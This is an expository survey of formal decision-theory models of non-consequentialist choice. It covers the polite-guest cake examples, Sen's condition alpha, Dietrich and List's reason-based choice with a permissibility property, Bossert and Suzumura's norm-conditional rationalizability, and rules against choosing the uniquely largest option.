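# Choosing an act because it is permissible: how non-consequentialist choice is modelled

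## Choice by consequences and the case of the polite guest

In decision theory, non-consequentialist choice is choice that depends on something besides what a person stands to get. A guest at a dinner party would enjoy the largest slice of cake but leaves it on the plate because taking it would be greedy. A driver waits at a red light on an empty road because the law requires it. Economists and philosophers ask whether the formal tools built for ordinary choice can describe such people, and whether the description must include a concern with the situation in which the choice takes place. Their models all respond to the same difficulty in the standard theory of rational choice, and they treat permissibility in four ways: as a feature of the act that the person cares about, as a limit on what the person may choose, as a part of the outcome, or as something whose absence brings a penalty.

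### Choices that a ranking explains

The standard theory begins with options, the things a person can choose, such as an apple, a banana or a coconut. It describes them without reference to the situation in which they come up. A context is a situation in which the person has to choose. In the simplest version of the theory, a context is just a menu, the set of options on offer. A choice function specifies which options the person chooses in each context. If K is a menu, C(K) is the set of options in K that the person chooses. If C(K) contains several options, they are tied.

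To explain a choice function, the theory looks for a preference relation, written ≽, where x ≽ y means that the person likes x at least as much as y. The relation rationalizes the choices if, in every context, the person chooses exactly those options that are at least as good as everything on offer:

C(K) = {x in K : x ≽ y for every y in K}

The decision theorists Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, use fruit to illustrate when a preference relation can account for an agent's choices. Their agent takes the apple whenever there is one, and takes the banana when the only alternative is the coconut. Ranking the apple above the banana and the banana above the coconut yields the right choice from all seven possible menus, including those with a single fruit. But if the agent takes the apple from all three fruits and the banana when only the apple and the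 banana are available, no preference relation fits. Choosing the apple from all three requires ranking it at least as high as the banana (apple ≽ banana), so the apple must also be among the choices from the pair.

So the theory can be wrong about someone, which is a point in its favour. In 1971 the economist Marcel Richter proved exactly when it is right. Say that a person reveals x to be at least as good as y by choosing x from some menu that also contains y. A rationalizing relation exists if and only if, for every menu K, the person's choices from K include every option on K that they have revealed, possibly across different menus, to be at least as good as everything on K. The relation may still fail to be a ranking in the everyday sense, which must be transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). To guarantee transitivity, choices must meet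 stronger conditions, such as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Many economists regard a preference relation that fits an agent's choices as a compact record of those choices, and claim nothing about the agent's mind. Dietrich and List think this explains too little. Someone who asks why you went into teaching rather than banking learns little from the answer "because I preferred it", and wants to know what drew you to teaching.

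### The polite guest

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) attacked the theory at a more basic level. He argued that the idea of judging choices consistent or inconsistent on their own is confused, and that one has to look at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. His main examples were guests with good manners.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give the case of the cake in its clearest form. A host offers a big, a medium and a small piece, and politeness forbids taking the biggest piece on offer. From all three, then, the guest may take the medium or the small piece. If the big piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one, because the medium piece is now the biggest. Suppose the guest is happy with any piece that manners allow, so that the choice function simply lists the permissible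 pieces. Two lines show that no preference relation over the pieces gives both verdicts:

- C({big, medium, small}) = {medium, small}, so medium ≽ small and small ≽ medium: the two are tied.
- C({medium, small}) = {small}, so small is strictly better than medium.

The argument nowhere assumes that the relation is transitive, so giving up transitivity does not rescue it.

The guest's choices violate Sen's condition α, or contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a menu remain choosable from any smaller menu that still contains it. For many purposes this is hard to deny, since the tallest pupil in a school, for example, is also the tallest in her class. But the guest can choose the medium piece when all three are available and cannot choose it once the big piece is removed, even though the guest was never going to take the big piece.

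A polite guest with a sweet tooth will take the largest piece that politeness permits, which is the medium piece when there are three and the small piece when there are two. This also violates α. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, study the general rule, which is to take the second largest piece when one piece is larger than all the others, and otherwise to take one of the joint largest. They found a set of conditions on choice functions that completely characterizes this rule. The guest's behaviour is therefore quite regular, but it satisfies different conditions from the ones choice theorists had assumed.

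A pair of examples suggests that choices alone cannot show whether the guest is polite or muddled. Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008) quotes at length Sen's story of a diner who takes nothing from a basket with one apple left, but takes an apple when the basket holds two. Sen points out that this pair of choices violates most of the usual consistency conditions, including α and the weak axiom. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who prefers apple pie to brownies, but switches to brownies when he learns that crème caramel is also available. Most people would find his switch odd. Yet both diners choose x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, so their choice functions are the same apart from the labels. Any test based only on this pattern must pass both diners or fail both. The difference between them is that there is a rule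 of good manners about taking the last apple and, as far as anyone knows, none about choosing brownies when crème caramel is available. This seems to support Sen's claim well, at least as a claim about what an observer can learn from a choice function alone.

One can reply that the medium piece is a different option when it is the largest. This restores a ranking, but if every change of context creates new options, some ranking will fit any behaviour.

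Violations of α can also arise from what a person learns from the menu, rather than from manners or morals. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura reconstruct the case with four outcomes, from best to worst: tea in a house free of cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house where people use cocaine, and taking cocaine. An offer of tea alone leaves open which kind of house it is, and the chance that it is free of cocaine may make the visit worthwhile. The offer of cocaine removes that chance. The person cares about outcomes throughout and chooses differently because of new information, whereas the guest at the cake plate learns nothing from the big piece about how the medium one will taste.

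### When the menu stays the same

Dietrich and List add a case in which even the menu stays the same. A professor votes for a university reform if the dean and the president followed the relevant procedures before the vote, and against it if they did not. In both cases her options are "reform" and "no reform", and the reform has, by stipulation, the same consequences. A ranking would have to put the reform above the status quo to fit one vote and below it to fit the other.

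If contexts were just menus, the theory could not represent the professor's behaviour, because a choice function gives one choice per menu and she makes two different choices from the same menu. Dietrich and List therefore allow a context to include other circumstances as well, such as a procedural breach, a default option, the culture in which the choice takes place, or the room temperature. A supermarket playing classical music and the same supermarket playing pop are two contexts with the same menu.

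The formalism thus represents background music and a breach of procedure in the same way, though one might feel that they should be kept apart. The professor could cite the breach as her reason, but a shopper whom the music nudges towards a more expensive wine probably could not cite the music. The standard theory cannot draw this distinction. It counts the polite guest as irrational in the same way as people who reverse a choice when an experimenter rewords the same two options. Dietrich and List call the guest's kind of behaviour sophisticated rationality and reversals under rewording bounded rationality. They attribute the theory's inability to separate the two to its lack of any account of how agents perceive their options.

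### What it means to choose by consequences

In this literature, a choice is consequentialist if it depends only on what the options are in themselves, not on the context or on an option's relation to it. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, describes consequentialism as evaluating an act solely by the consequences it may induce. The two formulations agree as long as the options are described carefully. Dietrich and List ask that the description of an option include everything that belongs to the consequences of choosing it, and that the description of the context cover only the situation, including the alternatives.

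Whether an agent counts as a consequentialist can depend on what the consequences include, which is open to dispute. In Perea's example, you have decided to walk out of a quarrel with your friend Barbara, and you would slam the door if you believed that she would have started shouting had you stayed. Because you leave, that shouting never happens. Your choice therefore depends on more than consequences if they include only what people actually do, but you are a consequentialist if they may also include what Barbara would have done. For the guest and the professor, the natural description of the outcome includes only the cake and the reform, and on that description neither of them chooses by consequences.

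Dietrich and List distinguish a broad and a narrow sense of non-consequentialist choice. The broad sense covers any agent who cares about the context or about how an option relates to it. The agents in Suzumura and Xu's *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism* can value having a choice for its own sake, so they rank "choosing x from A" against "choosing y from B". Someone who would rather pick a film out of fifty than be offered only that film is non-consequentialist in this sense, even though no norm is involved.

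An agent who is non-consequentialist in the narrow sense cares about whether an option is permissible in its context, by the standard of politeness, law or morality. Every such agent is also non-consequentialist in the broad sense. The converse is false, since people with no norm in mind can make choices much like the guest's. For example, a shopper might be willing to buy any banana longer than the average of the batch. If the bananas are 14, 16, 20 and 22 centimetres long, the average is 18 and the 20-centimetre banana qualifies. Without the two short ones, the average rises to 21 and only the 22-centimetre one qualifies, so condition α fails as it did with the cake.

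People can behave the same way for different motives. Suppose two drivers stop at a red light on an empty road with a camera overhead. One stops because she considers a fine worse than waiting half a minute, and the law matters to her only because breaking it leads to the fine. The other stops only because the law requires it. As long as the camera works, nobody could tell them apart by watching. If the camera breaks and both drivers know it, only the law-abiding driver waits. If instead the city withdraws the legal duty to stop at this light but forgets to switch off the camera, only the driver who fears the fine waits. Of the two, only the law-abiding driver is non-consequentialist in the narrow sense.

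Consequentialist choice is different from consequentialism as a moral theory. The moral theory, of which utilitarianism is the best-known version, typically holds that an act is right if and only if it brings about the best consequences available, and it needs a standard of better and worse outcomes for the world. Consequentialist choice describes how an agent chooses, and the agent's standard can be entirely selfish. The guest who always grabs the biggest piece and the driver who fears the fine both choose by consequences.

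Conversely, a theory can evaluate options by welfare alone and still be classed as non-consequentialist. Dietrich and List discuss satisficing utilitarianism, on which an option is permissible if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every available alternative. Consider three policies with totals of 100, 85 and 70. In a choice between 100 and 85 both are permissible, and likewise between 85 and 70, since 70 exceeds 0.8 times 85, which is 68. But between 100 and 70 only the policy with 100 is permissible. To match the first two verdicts, a transitive ranking would have to tie 100 with 85 and 85 with 70. It would then also tie 100 with 70, which contradicts the third verdict. Because the permissibility of the policy with 70 depends on what else is available, Dietrich and List class the theory as non-consequentialist. A utilitarian legislator may also want citizens who stop at red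 lights without thinking about the fine, because she believes a city full of such drivers has fewer accidents.

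## Permissibility as a property the agent cares about

In Dietrich and List's model, a polite guest choosing a piece of cake sees each piece as a bundle of properties, such as "medium-sized" and "polite to take", and picks the piece with the most attractive bundle. Taking the medium piece is polite if there is a bigger one but rude otherwise, so the same piece can attract the guest in one context and put the guest off in another, without any change in what the guest likes.

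Dietrich and List introduce the idea with a shopper choosing a yoghurt. She may care whether it is low-fat, fruity or sweetened, but not whether its label has an even number of letters. She takes a low-fat cherry yoghurt over a full-fat, sweetened vanilla one because she prefers the first combination of properties. Economists have described goods by their characteristics since the 1960s. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz calls the model "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", a standard tool of decision analysis, which he likes, that evaluates each option by a list of its attributes. He considers it new that the properties that count may differ from one situation to the next, but adds that choices can vary with the menu without this flexibility. That seems right for the polite guest, who can care about the same properties at every party, provided that properties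 can concern the situation as well as the cake.

### Three kinds of property

Dietrich and List treat a property as a feature of a pair (x, K), where x is an option and K is a context. The extension of a property is the set of all pairs that have it. The extension of "polite to take" includes the medium piece paired with the menu of three pieces, but not with the menu of two. A set of options would be enough to define "low-fat" for yoghurts, but not "polite to take", because the medium piece would have to be both in the set and outside it. Dietrich and List leave out properties that every pair has or that no pair has, since these could never distinguish one choice from another. Two different properties may have the same extension. "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" apply to the same foods, but a shopper may respond to them differently.

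Properties defined in this way fall into three kinds:

- An option property depends only on the option. If x has it in one context, x has it in every context.
- A context property depends only on the context. If one option has it in K, every option has it in K.
- A relational property depends on both. The same option can have it in one context and lack it in another, and two options can differ in it within a single context.

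Dietrich and List illustrate the three kinds of property with a basket of fruit at a dinner party, a variant of Sen's story about the last apple. "Big", "medium" and "small" are option properties, because a big banana is big in any basket. "Chocolate-offering" is a context property, which holds whenever the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit. "Polite" is a relational property, which a fruit has if it is not the last of its kind in the basket. An apple therefore loses it when somebody takes the only other apple.

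### Reasons structures

To explain an agent's choices, the modeller first lists the properties that might matter to the agent. For the fruit basket, these are big, medium, small, chocolate-offering and polite. The full bundle of x in context K, written F(x, K), is all the listed properties that x has in that context. The modeller then attributes to the agent a reasons structure, which has two parts.

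The first part is a salience function M, which assigns to each context K the set M(K) of properties that the agent cares about in K. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient. The function must satisfy an invariance constraint, which requires that the same properties be salient in any two contexts with the same context properties. Without the constraint, a modeller could explain any change in behaviour by saying that the agent had started to care about something else. Dietrich and List's character Weak-willed William has good manners until he smells chocolate. The constraint allows this because "chocolate-offering" is a context property that separates the two situations. If William were offered two baskets on separate occasions, neither containing chocolate, the constraint would not allow his manners to lapse at only one of them unless the modeller could name some other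 feature that distinguished the two situations.

The second part is a ranking of bundles, written ≥, where S ≥ T means that the agent likes S at least as much as T. The ranking is the same in every context. Dietrich and List place no conditions on it at the start, so it may leave some bundles unranked or even contain cycles.

The two parts together determine what the agent does. The agent perceives an option x in the context K as the bundle of those properties that x has there and that are salient there:

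x_K = F(x, K) ∩ M(K)

The agent then chooses every available option whose perceived bundle is at least as good as the perceived bundle of everything else on offer:

C(K) = {x in K : x_K ≥ y_K for every y in K}

This is the standard rule from choice theory with bundles in place of options. With some rankings, the rule may select nothing. Suppose an agent prefers bundle A to B, B to C and C to A. When all three are available, none is at least as good as both of the others.

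The context can change either set in the intersection. It can change which properties an option has, which matters if the agent cares about relational or context properties. Dietrich and List call this context-related motivation. It can also change which properties the agent cares about, which they call context-variant motivation. William shows both kinds, since he sometimes cares about politeness and sometimes does not.

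### Polite Pauline

Polite Pauline shows only the first kind. She avoids taking the last fruit of any kind and, subject to that, wants a large one. If every fruit in the basket is the last of its kind, she takes the largest. In every context, her salient properties are big, medium, small and polite, and she ranks the bundles as follows:

{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}

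Suppose the basket holds two small apples and one big banana. Taking an apple is polite because another would remain, but taking the only banana is not. Pauline perceives each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}. She ranks {small, polite} above {big}, so she takes an apple. She is indifferent between the two apples because she perceives them as the same bundle. Dietrich and List (2013) spell out this indifference in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, an earlier draft of the model. The choice set therefore contains both apples but not the banana.

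Small changes to the basket change her choice:

| Basket | How Pauline perceives the fruit | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Two small apples, one big banana | Apples {small, polite}, banana {big} | Either apple |
| One small apple, one big banana | Apple {small}, banana {big} | The banana |
| Two small apples, two big bananas | Apples {small, polite}, bananas {big, polite} | Either banana |

The second basket is the first with one apple removed. Pauline was willing to take the remaining apple from the first basket but now takes the banana. She therefore violates Sen's condition α, as the guest at the cake plate does, and no ranking of the fruits fits both choices. Her ranking of bundles fits both, because it can place {small, polite} above {big} and {big} above {small}.

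### The permissibility property

Dietrich and List generalize from Pauline to any agent who is non-consequentialist in the narrow sense. They introduce a relational property P, which an option has in a context if and only if choosing it there is permissible. They suppose that P is salient in every context and that every bundle containing P ranks above every bundle without it.

The agent therefore never chooses an impermissible option when a permissible one is available. The agent would choose the impermissible option only if its perceived bundle were at least as good as the permissible option's, but a bundle that lacks P ranks strictly lower, whatever other properties it contains. A guest who would be rude to get an enormous slice may still care about P, and a reasons structure can represent this guest, but only if it doesn't give P this priority.

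When several options are permissible, the agent's other concerns decide between them. In the cake example, if P is the only salient property and all three pieces are on the plate, the guest perceives the medium and small pieces as {P} and the big piece as the empty bundle. The medium and small pieces tie, so the guest may take either. With two pieces left, only the small one has P. The guest who is happy with any piece that manners allow chooses this way. If size is also salient and the guest prefers larger pieces, {medium, P} ranks above {small, P}, and the guest chooses like the polite guest with a sweet tooth.

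Dietrich and List apply a ranking of the same shape to a moral puzzle inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin. A planner can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options produce total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Many people would save the 10,000 rather than cure the young person, and save the billions rather than the 10,000, but cure the young person rather than save the billions. No transitive ranking of the three options fits these circular verdicts. Dietrich and List call an option disrespectful if it leaves someone with a loss very much greater than anyone would suffer under some available alternative. Saving the billions is disrespectful when the planner could cure the young person instead, but not otherwise. They rank every bundle of properties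 that lacks this one above every bundle that includes it, and otherwise rank by welfare. This transitive ranking yields all three verdicts. When all three options are available, it selects saving the 10,000, because saving the billions is disrespectful and curing the young person produces less welfare.

When no option is permissible, no perceived bundle contains P, and the agent's other concerns again determine the choice. This is why Pauline takes the banana from the second basket. One may doubt that a polite person would take the largest fruit just because every choice was rude. The model can also represent a guest who takes as little as possible in that situation. This guest ranks {big, polite} above {small, polite} but {small} above {big}, so size counts in favour of a fruit when taking it is polite and against it when taking it is rude. Dietrich and List call such a ranking holistic,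 because how one property counts depends on which others accompany it.

P has no degrees, so if an agent with no permissible option wants to commit the lesser wrong, the modeller must list further properties. One theory that Dietrich and List discuss, which Robert Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights, has a separate property for each right that an option would violate and ranks bundles by how few of these they contain. An agent with this ranking would violate one right rather than three. A stricter version permits only options that violate no rights, so it permits nothing when every available option violates some right. The mathematics allows this if some bundles are not at least as good as themselves, which the choice rule requires if murder is to be impermissible even when it is the only option. This result is less useful for an actual person, because someone in a dilemma still does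 something, and Dietrich and List require an agent's choice function to select at least one option in every context.

### When two norms conflict

An agent may care about more than one norm. Suppose a driver taking a badly injured passenger to hospital comes to a red light on an empty road, where the law requires her to wait even in an emergency and morality requires her to drive on. If P means "permitted by both law and morality", neither waiting nor driving on has P, so her choice depends on whatever else she cares about, perhaps the time or the petrol. This misdescribes a driver who is torn between the two norms.

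It is better to give each norm its own property, as Dietrich and List do when they translate Bossert and Suzumura's work on norms into their own terms. The driver then perceives waiting as {legal} and driving on as {moral}. If she respects both norms, she ranks {legal, moral} highest and the empty bundle lowest. The norms don't determine how she ranks {legal} against {moral}, since the law forbids driving on and morality forbids waiting. She drives on if she ranks {moral} higher, waits if she ranks {legal} higher, and may do either if she ranks them equally.

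She might also leave the two bundles unranked because she finds law and morality impossible to compare. Neither option is then at least as good as the other, so the choice rule given above selects nothing. Dietrich and List also consider a more lenient rule, which selects every option that no available alternative strictly beats. Under that rule, both waiting and driving on would be acceptable. The two rules can differ only when an agent has left some bundles unranked.

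More norms bring more conflicts, and agents who agree on which norm matters most may still choose differently. Suppose one option satisfies only the moral norm and another satisfies the law and good manners but not the moral norm. An agent who treats the norms as a checklist, with morality first, chooses the first option because only it satisfies the norm at the top of the list. An agent who adds up weights, with 3 for morality and 2 each for law and manners, chooses the second option by 4 to 3. Dietrich and List's framework can represent either agent. It also allows holistic rankings, which are needed to represent an agent for whom legality does not always count in an option's favour. Dietrich and List quote the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that the illegality of an act is sometimes a reason to do it, for instance as a protest against a law that interferes with private life.

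### Where the norm's verdicts come from

The model cannot predict what a polite guest will do until someone specifies which acts are polite, and so which options have the property P. In their work on moral theories, Dietrich and List represent a norm's verdicts by a rightness function R, which assigns to each context K the set R(K) of available options that the norm permits there. An option x has the property P in K exactly when x is in R(K). For the politeness norm about cake, R gives the same sets as the choice function of the guest who is happy with any piece that manners allow. R is mathematically a choice function, but it records what a norm permits instead of what a person does. R(K) may also be empty, in which case the agent faces a moral dilemma.

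Contexts can include whatever the norm takes into account, even the identity of the agent. Dietrich and List discuss a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by, Jim, kills the tenth. A theory that forbids killing and distinguishes sharply between killing and letting die permits Jim to refuse, even though the captain then kills all ten, but it does not permit the captain to kill them. Whether the outcome "the captain kills ten" is permissible therefore depends on who is choosing.

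Because R is separate from the reasons structure, the norm and the agent's motivation can vary independently. A guest who knows the rules of the table and still grabs the biggest piece faces the same R as the polite guest, and P applies to the same pieces, but P is not salient for this guest. Conversely, the norm can change while the agent's salience function and ranking stay the same. If the law-abiding driver on the empty road cares about legality first and speed second, then while the duty to stop is in force, she perceives waiting as {legal} and driving on as {quick}, and she waits. If the city withdraws the duty, driving on becomes {legal, quick} and she drives on.

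Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, had already drawn a related distinction between motivating reasons, which affect the preferences a person actually has, and normative reasons, which bear on the preferences the person ought to have. A reckless driver has a normative reason to slow down, because his driving is dangerous, even if the danger does not motivate him. In their later work, a norm can have its own reasons structure, which specifies the properties that make acts permissible and how to weigh them. Two moral theories may differ completely in these properties and still permit the same acts. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism largely agree on which acts are permissible. If they do, P has the same extension under all three, and an agent who cares only about P will behave the same whichever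 theory is correct.

R does not distinguish merely permissible acts from those that go beyond the call of duty. Dietrich and List suggest adding a second function that selects the permissible options that a saint or hero would choose. An agent for whom P is the only salient property has no use for this function, because they rank all permissible options equally. An agent who wants to do more than the minimum must also care about something other than P.

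### Which choices the model can explain

Some patterns of choice cannot be explained this way once the list of properties is fixed. Dietrich and List identify two conditions that distinguish the choice functions a reasons structure can generate from those it cannot.

Axiom 1 concerns a single context. If two available options have exactly the same listed properties there, the agent chooses both or neither.

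Axiom 3 connects different contexts and is a version of Richter's condition for bundles. Say that an agent reveals a bundle S to be at least as good as a bundle T by choosing, in some context, an option whose full bundle is S when an option whose full bundle is T is also available. The axiom requires that if S is available in a context, and the agent has revealed S to be at least as good as every full bundle available there, then the agent chooses some option with the bundle S. (Axiom 2 is a weaker condition that follows from Axiom 3.)

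By the characterization theorem (Theorem 1), some reasons structure built from the listed properties generates an agent's choices if and only if the choices satisfy Axioms 1 and 3. To prove the "if" direction, let every listed property be salient in every context, and rank bundle S at least as high as bundle T whenever the agent has revealed S to be at least as good as T. If the agent chooses x in some context, then x's bundle ranks at least as high as every bundle available there, so the choice rule selects x. Conversely, if the rule selects x, then Axiom 3 implies that the agent chooses some option with the same bundle as x, and Axiom 1 implies that the agent chooses x too.

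The other direction depends on the invariance constraint. Axiom 1 holds because the agent perceives options with the same full bundle in the same way. For Axiom 3, suppose the agent chooses S over T in one context, and that both are also available in another. A full bundle includes the context properties of the situation it occurs in, so the two contexts have the same context properties. The constraint then implies that the agent cares about the same properties in both, so if S is at least as good as T in the first context, it is also at least as good in the second. Without the constraint, the agent could care about different properties in the two contexts, and the comparison might not carry over.

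To see what would refute the model, keep the five properties of the fruit basket and suppose an agent makes the following choices:

- From two small apples and one big banana, the agent takes an apple.
- From two small bananas and one big apple, the agent takes the big apple every time and would never take a banana.

In both baskets the available bundles are {small, polite} and {big}. By taking an apple from the first basket, the agent reveals {small, polite} to be at least as good as both bundles. Axiom 3 then requires the agent to be willing to take a small banana from the second basket, but this agent is not willing to. No salience function or ranking can fit these choices as long as the list contains only these five properties.

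A reader will probably guess that this agent just likes apples, and adding "apple" to the list removes the conflict because the two baskets then offer different bundles. Whether a record refutes the model therefore depends on the list, and a modeller who could add properties without limit could explain any record. But the modeller can also use this dependence to test whether a particular property is needed. If the list contains only the three sizes, Pauline's choices violate Axiom 3, and adding "polite" removes the violation. She takes a small apple when a big banana is available, then takes the banana when one apple has gone, although the bundles on offer are {small} and {big} both times.

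The more specific hypothesis that an agent always gives P priority is much easier to refute. A single impermissible choice is enough if a permissible option was available and the modeller has the norm right. William refutes it by taking the only big banana from a basket that also holds two small apples and a chocolate-covered pear. His choices still satisfy both axioms, because the property "chocolate-offering" distinguishes this basket from those where he behaves well.

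### Telling which properties are salient

The theorem guarantees that a reasons structure exists, but there may be several, and they can imply quite different accounts of what moves the agent. The construction in the proof makes every listed property salient, which Dietrich and List concede may be psychologically implausible. Schwarz gives an example in which you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which the colour of the cup is the only salient property predicts your choice correctly, even though you do not care about the colour. He objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property salient. They could define the salient properties as the agent's reasons, but then the model could not also explain what a reason is.

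Dietrich and List offer some ways to choose between explanations. A modeller can prefer the one with fewer salient properties, count a property as salient only if it makes a difference to choices, or ask the agent. The second method works for the cups, since one can serve the tea in a red cup and see whether the agent's choice changes. It works less well for permissibility. At Pauline's party, "permitted by good manners" and "not the last of its kind" apply to the same fruits, so no basket can show which property she cares about. Only a change in etiquette would separate them. If it became polite to finish a dish, Pauline would start taking last apples if she cared about manners, but not if she disliked leaving none for others. Which explanation is right therefore affects what one should predict in contexts not yet observed.

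Asking the agent why she acted may not reveal which properties she cares about, as Schwarz's other example shows. Asked why you are carrying an umbrella, you answer that it is raining. That is a good reason, but you value staying dry, and the rain only makes the umbrella a means to that. Schwarz concludes that some reasons concern what a person ultimately cares about, while others concern what will bring it about. Dietrich and List's salient properties are reasons of the first kind. The driver who stops at the red light only to avoid a fine can therefore sincerely say that she stopped because driving on was illegal, even though legality is not among her salient properties.

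## Norms as limits on what may be chosen

A polite guest may treat the biggest piece of cake as unavailable, as if it were on someone else's plate, and choose among the rest by taste alone. On this view, a norm removes options before the guest consults her preferences. Those preferences concern only the cake, so she does not have to weigh manners against it.

### Self-imposed constraints

Sen modelled choice in this way in his 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. His agent first narrows the menu K to a permissible subset, written here as A(K). She then looks for a maximal option in A(K), meaning that she strictly prefers no other option in A(K) to it. If she cannot compare two permissible options, she may therefore take either. Sen calls the restriction self-imposed because nobody stops the guest from taking the big piece.

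Theorem 6.1 of the same paper shows that such constraints can be expressed as preferences. For a given menu, one can rank every permissible option above every impermissible one and keep the agent's own order among the permissible ones. Maximizing this new ranking over the whole menu gives the same choices as maximizing the agent's original ranking over A(K). For the guest with a sweet tooth, the new ranking is medium, small, big when all three pieces are on offer, and small, medium when the big piece is gone. The ranking has to change with the menu because no single ranking would produce both of the guest's choices.

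Sen called the result an "as if" preference and warned that it need not reflect what the person desires. It ranks the big piece last on the menu of three, although the guest would enjoy that piece most. A host who used this ranking to please her would give her a piece she enjoys less.

### Norm-conditional rationalizability

Sen starts from a constraint and a preference and derives the choices. An observer usually sees the choices and may know the norm, but has to infer the preference. Bossert and Suzumura worked out when there is a preference that, given the norm, accounts for the observed choices.

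They represent a norm as a set N of pairs (K, x), each of which records that the norm forbids choosing x from the menu K. For a diner who can take either one apple or nothing, the norm against taking the last apple consists of a single pair, made up of that menu and the apple. The permissible options on a menu are those that N does not forbid there:

A(K) = {x in K : (K, x) is not in N}

A preference relation ≽ rationalizes the choices conditionally on the norm if, on every menu,

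C(K) = {x in A(K) : x ≽ y for every y in A(K)}

If N is empty, this is the standard theory. Otherwise, the agent's choice only has to be at least as good as the other permissible options, which changes what an observer can learn from it. If manners forbid the big piece and the guest takes the medium one, the host learns that she likes it at least as much as the small one, but learns nothing about how much she likes the big one. If the norm forbids taking a piece only when it is larger than all the others, the host could find out by putting out a second big piece of the same size.

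The main characterization is Richter's condition, restricted to permissible options. Some relation rationalizes the agent's choices if and only if, from every menu, she chooses each permissible option that her choices reveal to be at least as good as every permissible option on that menu. These revealed comparisons may come from different menus. The condition is necessary because any relation that fits the choices must contain all the revealed comparisons, and would therefore select such an option. It is sufficient because, when it holds, the revealed comparisons form a relation that rationalizes the choices.

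Treating norms as limits on what may be chosen distinguishes the two diners, whose choice functions are the same apart from the labels. When one apple remains, the norm against taking the last apple leaves the first diner only one permissible option, which is to take nothing. His choice therefore does not conflict with his taking an apple from a basket of two. No norm applies to the second diner, who switches from apple pie to brownies when he hears about the crème caramel. By choosing the brownies from all three desserts, he reveals that he considers them at least as good as the pie. He should then be willing to choose them when only brownies and pie are available, but he is not.

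Norm-followers can fail the test too. Suppose a guest who never takes the biggest piece is offered a big, a medium and a small piece at one party, and a huge, a medium and a small piece at another. She takes only the medium piece at the first party and only the small piece at the second. Her rule permits the medium and small pieces at both parties, so no preference relation fits her choices.

The test is informative only if the modeller decides what the norm forbids without looking at the choices. Otherwise the modeller could declare every unchosen option forbidden, making A(K) equal to C(K) on every menu, and complete indifference among the options would fit any behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on the content of N, though they stress that they do not regard every possible norm as desirable. Evidence about the norm therefore has to come from etiquette, law or the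 agent's own account. The model also assumes that the agent never chooses a forbidden option, so it does not cover someone who breaks a norm when the gain is large enough.

The relation in the theorem need not be transitive. Suppose a guest takes cake over pie, pie over fruit and fruit over cake from three two-item menus, and manners allow every option. She passes the basic test because she never refuses an option that she has directly revealed to be at least as good as everything on the menu. To guarantee a transitive relation, Bossert and Suzumura also count comparisons that follow from chains of revealed ones. Pie then counts as at least as good as cake by way of fruit, so she fails because she isn't willing to take pie from the menu of pie and cake. An intermediate version of the test counts a chain only when it closes a loop. It excludes such cycles but doesn't require the agent to compare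 every pair of options that a chain connects.

Listing menus and forbidden options is not always enough to describe a norm. In *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, Jullien (2013) imagines a guest, Mike, who leaves the last apple when it is on the plate but accepts it when the host hands it to him. The menu is an apple or nothing in both cases, so no set of menu-option pairs can forbid the apple in one and allow it in the other. One can fix this by letting N refer to contexts, which may include who is offering the apple. Mike also declines the apple, out of shame, when the drunkest guest at the party thrusts it at him and shouts that good manners can go to hell. It is less clear that any rule of etiquette forbids him to accept in this case. A constraint model that keeps his preferences fixed has to include such a rule, even though he might be declining only because he is embarrassed.

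### Never choosing the uniquely largest

Baigent and Gaertner instead give conditions for the rule of taking the second largest piece of cake unless several pieces tie for largest. These conditions concern only the choice function, so an observer can test for the rule without needing a list of forbidden acts. Bossert and Suzumura restate the rule using a transitive ranking of the options, which for cake is a ranking by size.

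The guest may therefore take either 150-gram piece when the pieces weigh 200, 150, 150 and 100 grams, and either 200-gram piece when they weigh 200, 200 and 150 grams. The rule selects nothing when there is only one piece, so it applies only to menus with at least two options.

Removing a piece smaller than the one the guest takes never changes the choice. Removing the largest piece changes the choice if there was a single second-largest piece, but not if two pieces tied for second, because they are then joint largest. The rule therefore violates Sen's condition α in some cases and not in others. An observer who saw the guest choose only between two unequal pieces would think that the guest wanted a small portion, since the guest always takes the smaller one. With three unequal pieces, the observer could tell the difference, because someone who wants a small portion takes the smallest and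 someone following the rule takes the middle one.

Bossert and Suzumura raise two objections. The first is that the formal rule's choice set contains all the pieces tied for largest, whereas the informal maxim lets the guest take one of them. This seems minor if one reads a choice set in the usual way, as a list of options any of which the agent might take. The second objection is more serious. Suppose the basket holds an apple and an orange, and the guest prefers apples. Passing over the apple is polite only if the other guests also prefer apples, and they may not.

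The difficulty arises because the rule uses a single ranking both to identify the forbidden item and to order what is left. Ranking pieces of cake by size can work for a guest with a sweet tooth, but not for one with a small appetite, because manners forbid her the biggest piece and she wants the smallest. In the constraint model, N and ≽ are separate, so N can forbid the big piece while ≽ favours small ones, and the guest with a small appetite chooses the small piece when all three are available.

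Even when the rule fits an agent's choices, it doesn't show why the agent follows it. Lahiri (2000), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Choosing The Second Best*, observes that altruism can lead a person to give up the unique best option, just as politeness can. The two motives would lead to different choices if the guest were served last and nobody else could have the big piece, but the rule doesn't specify who is served next.

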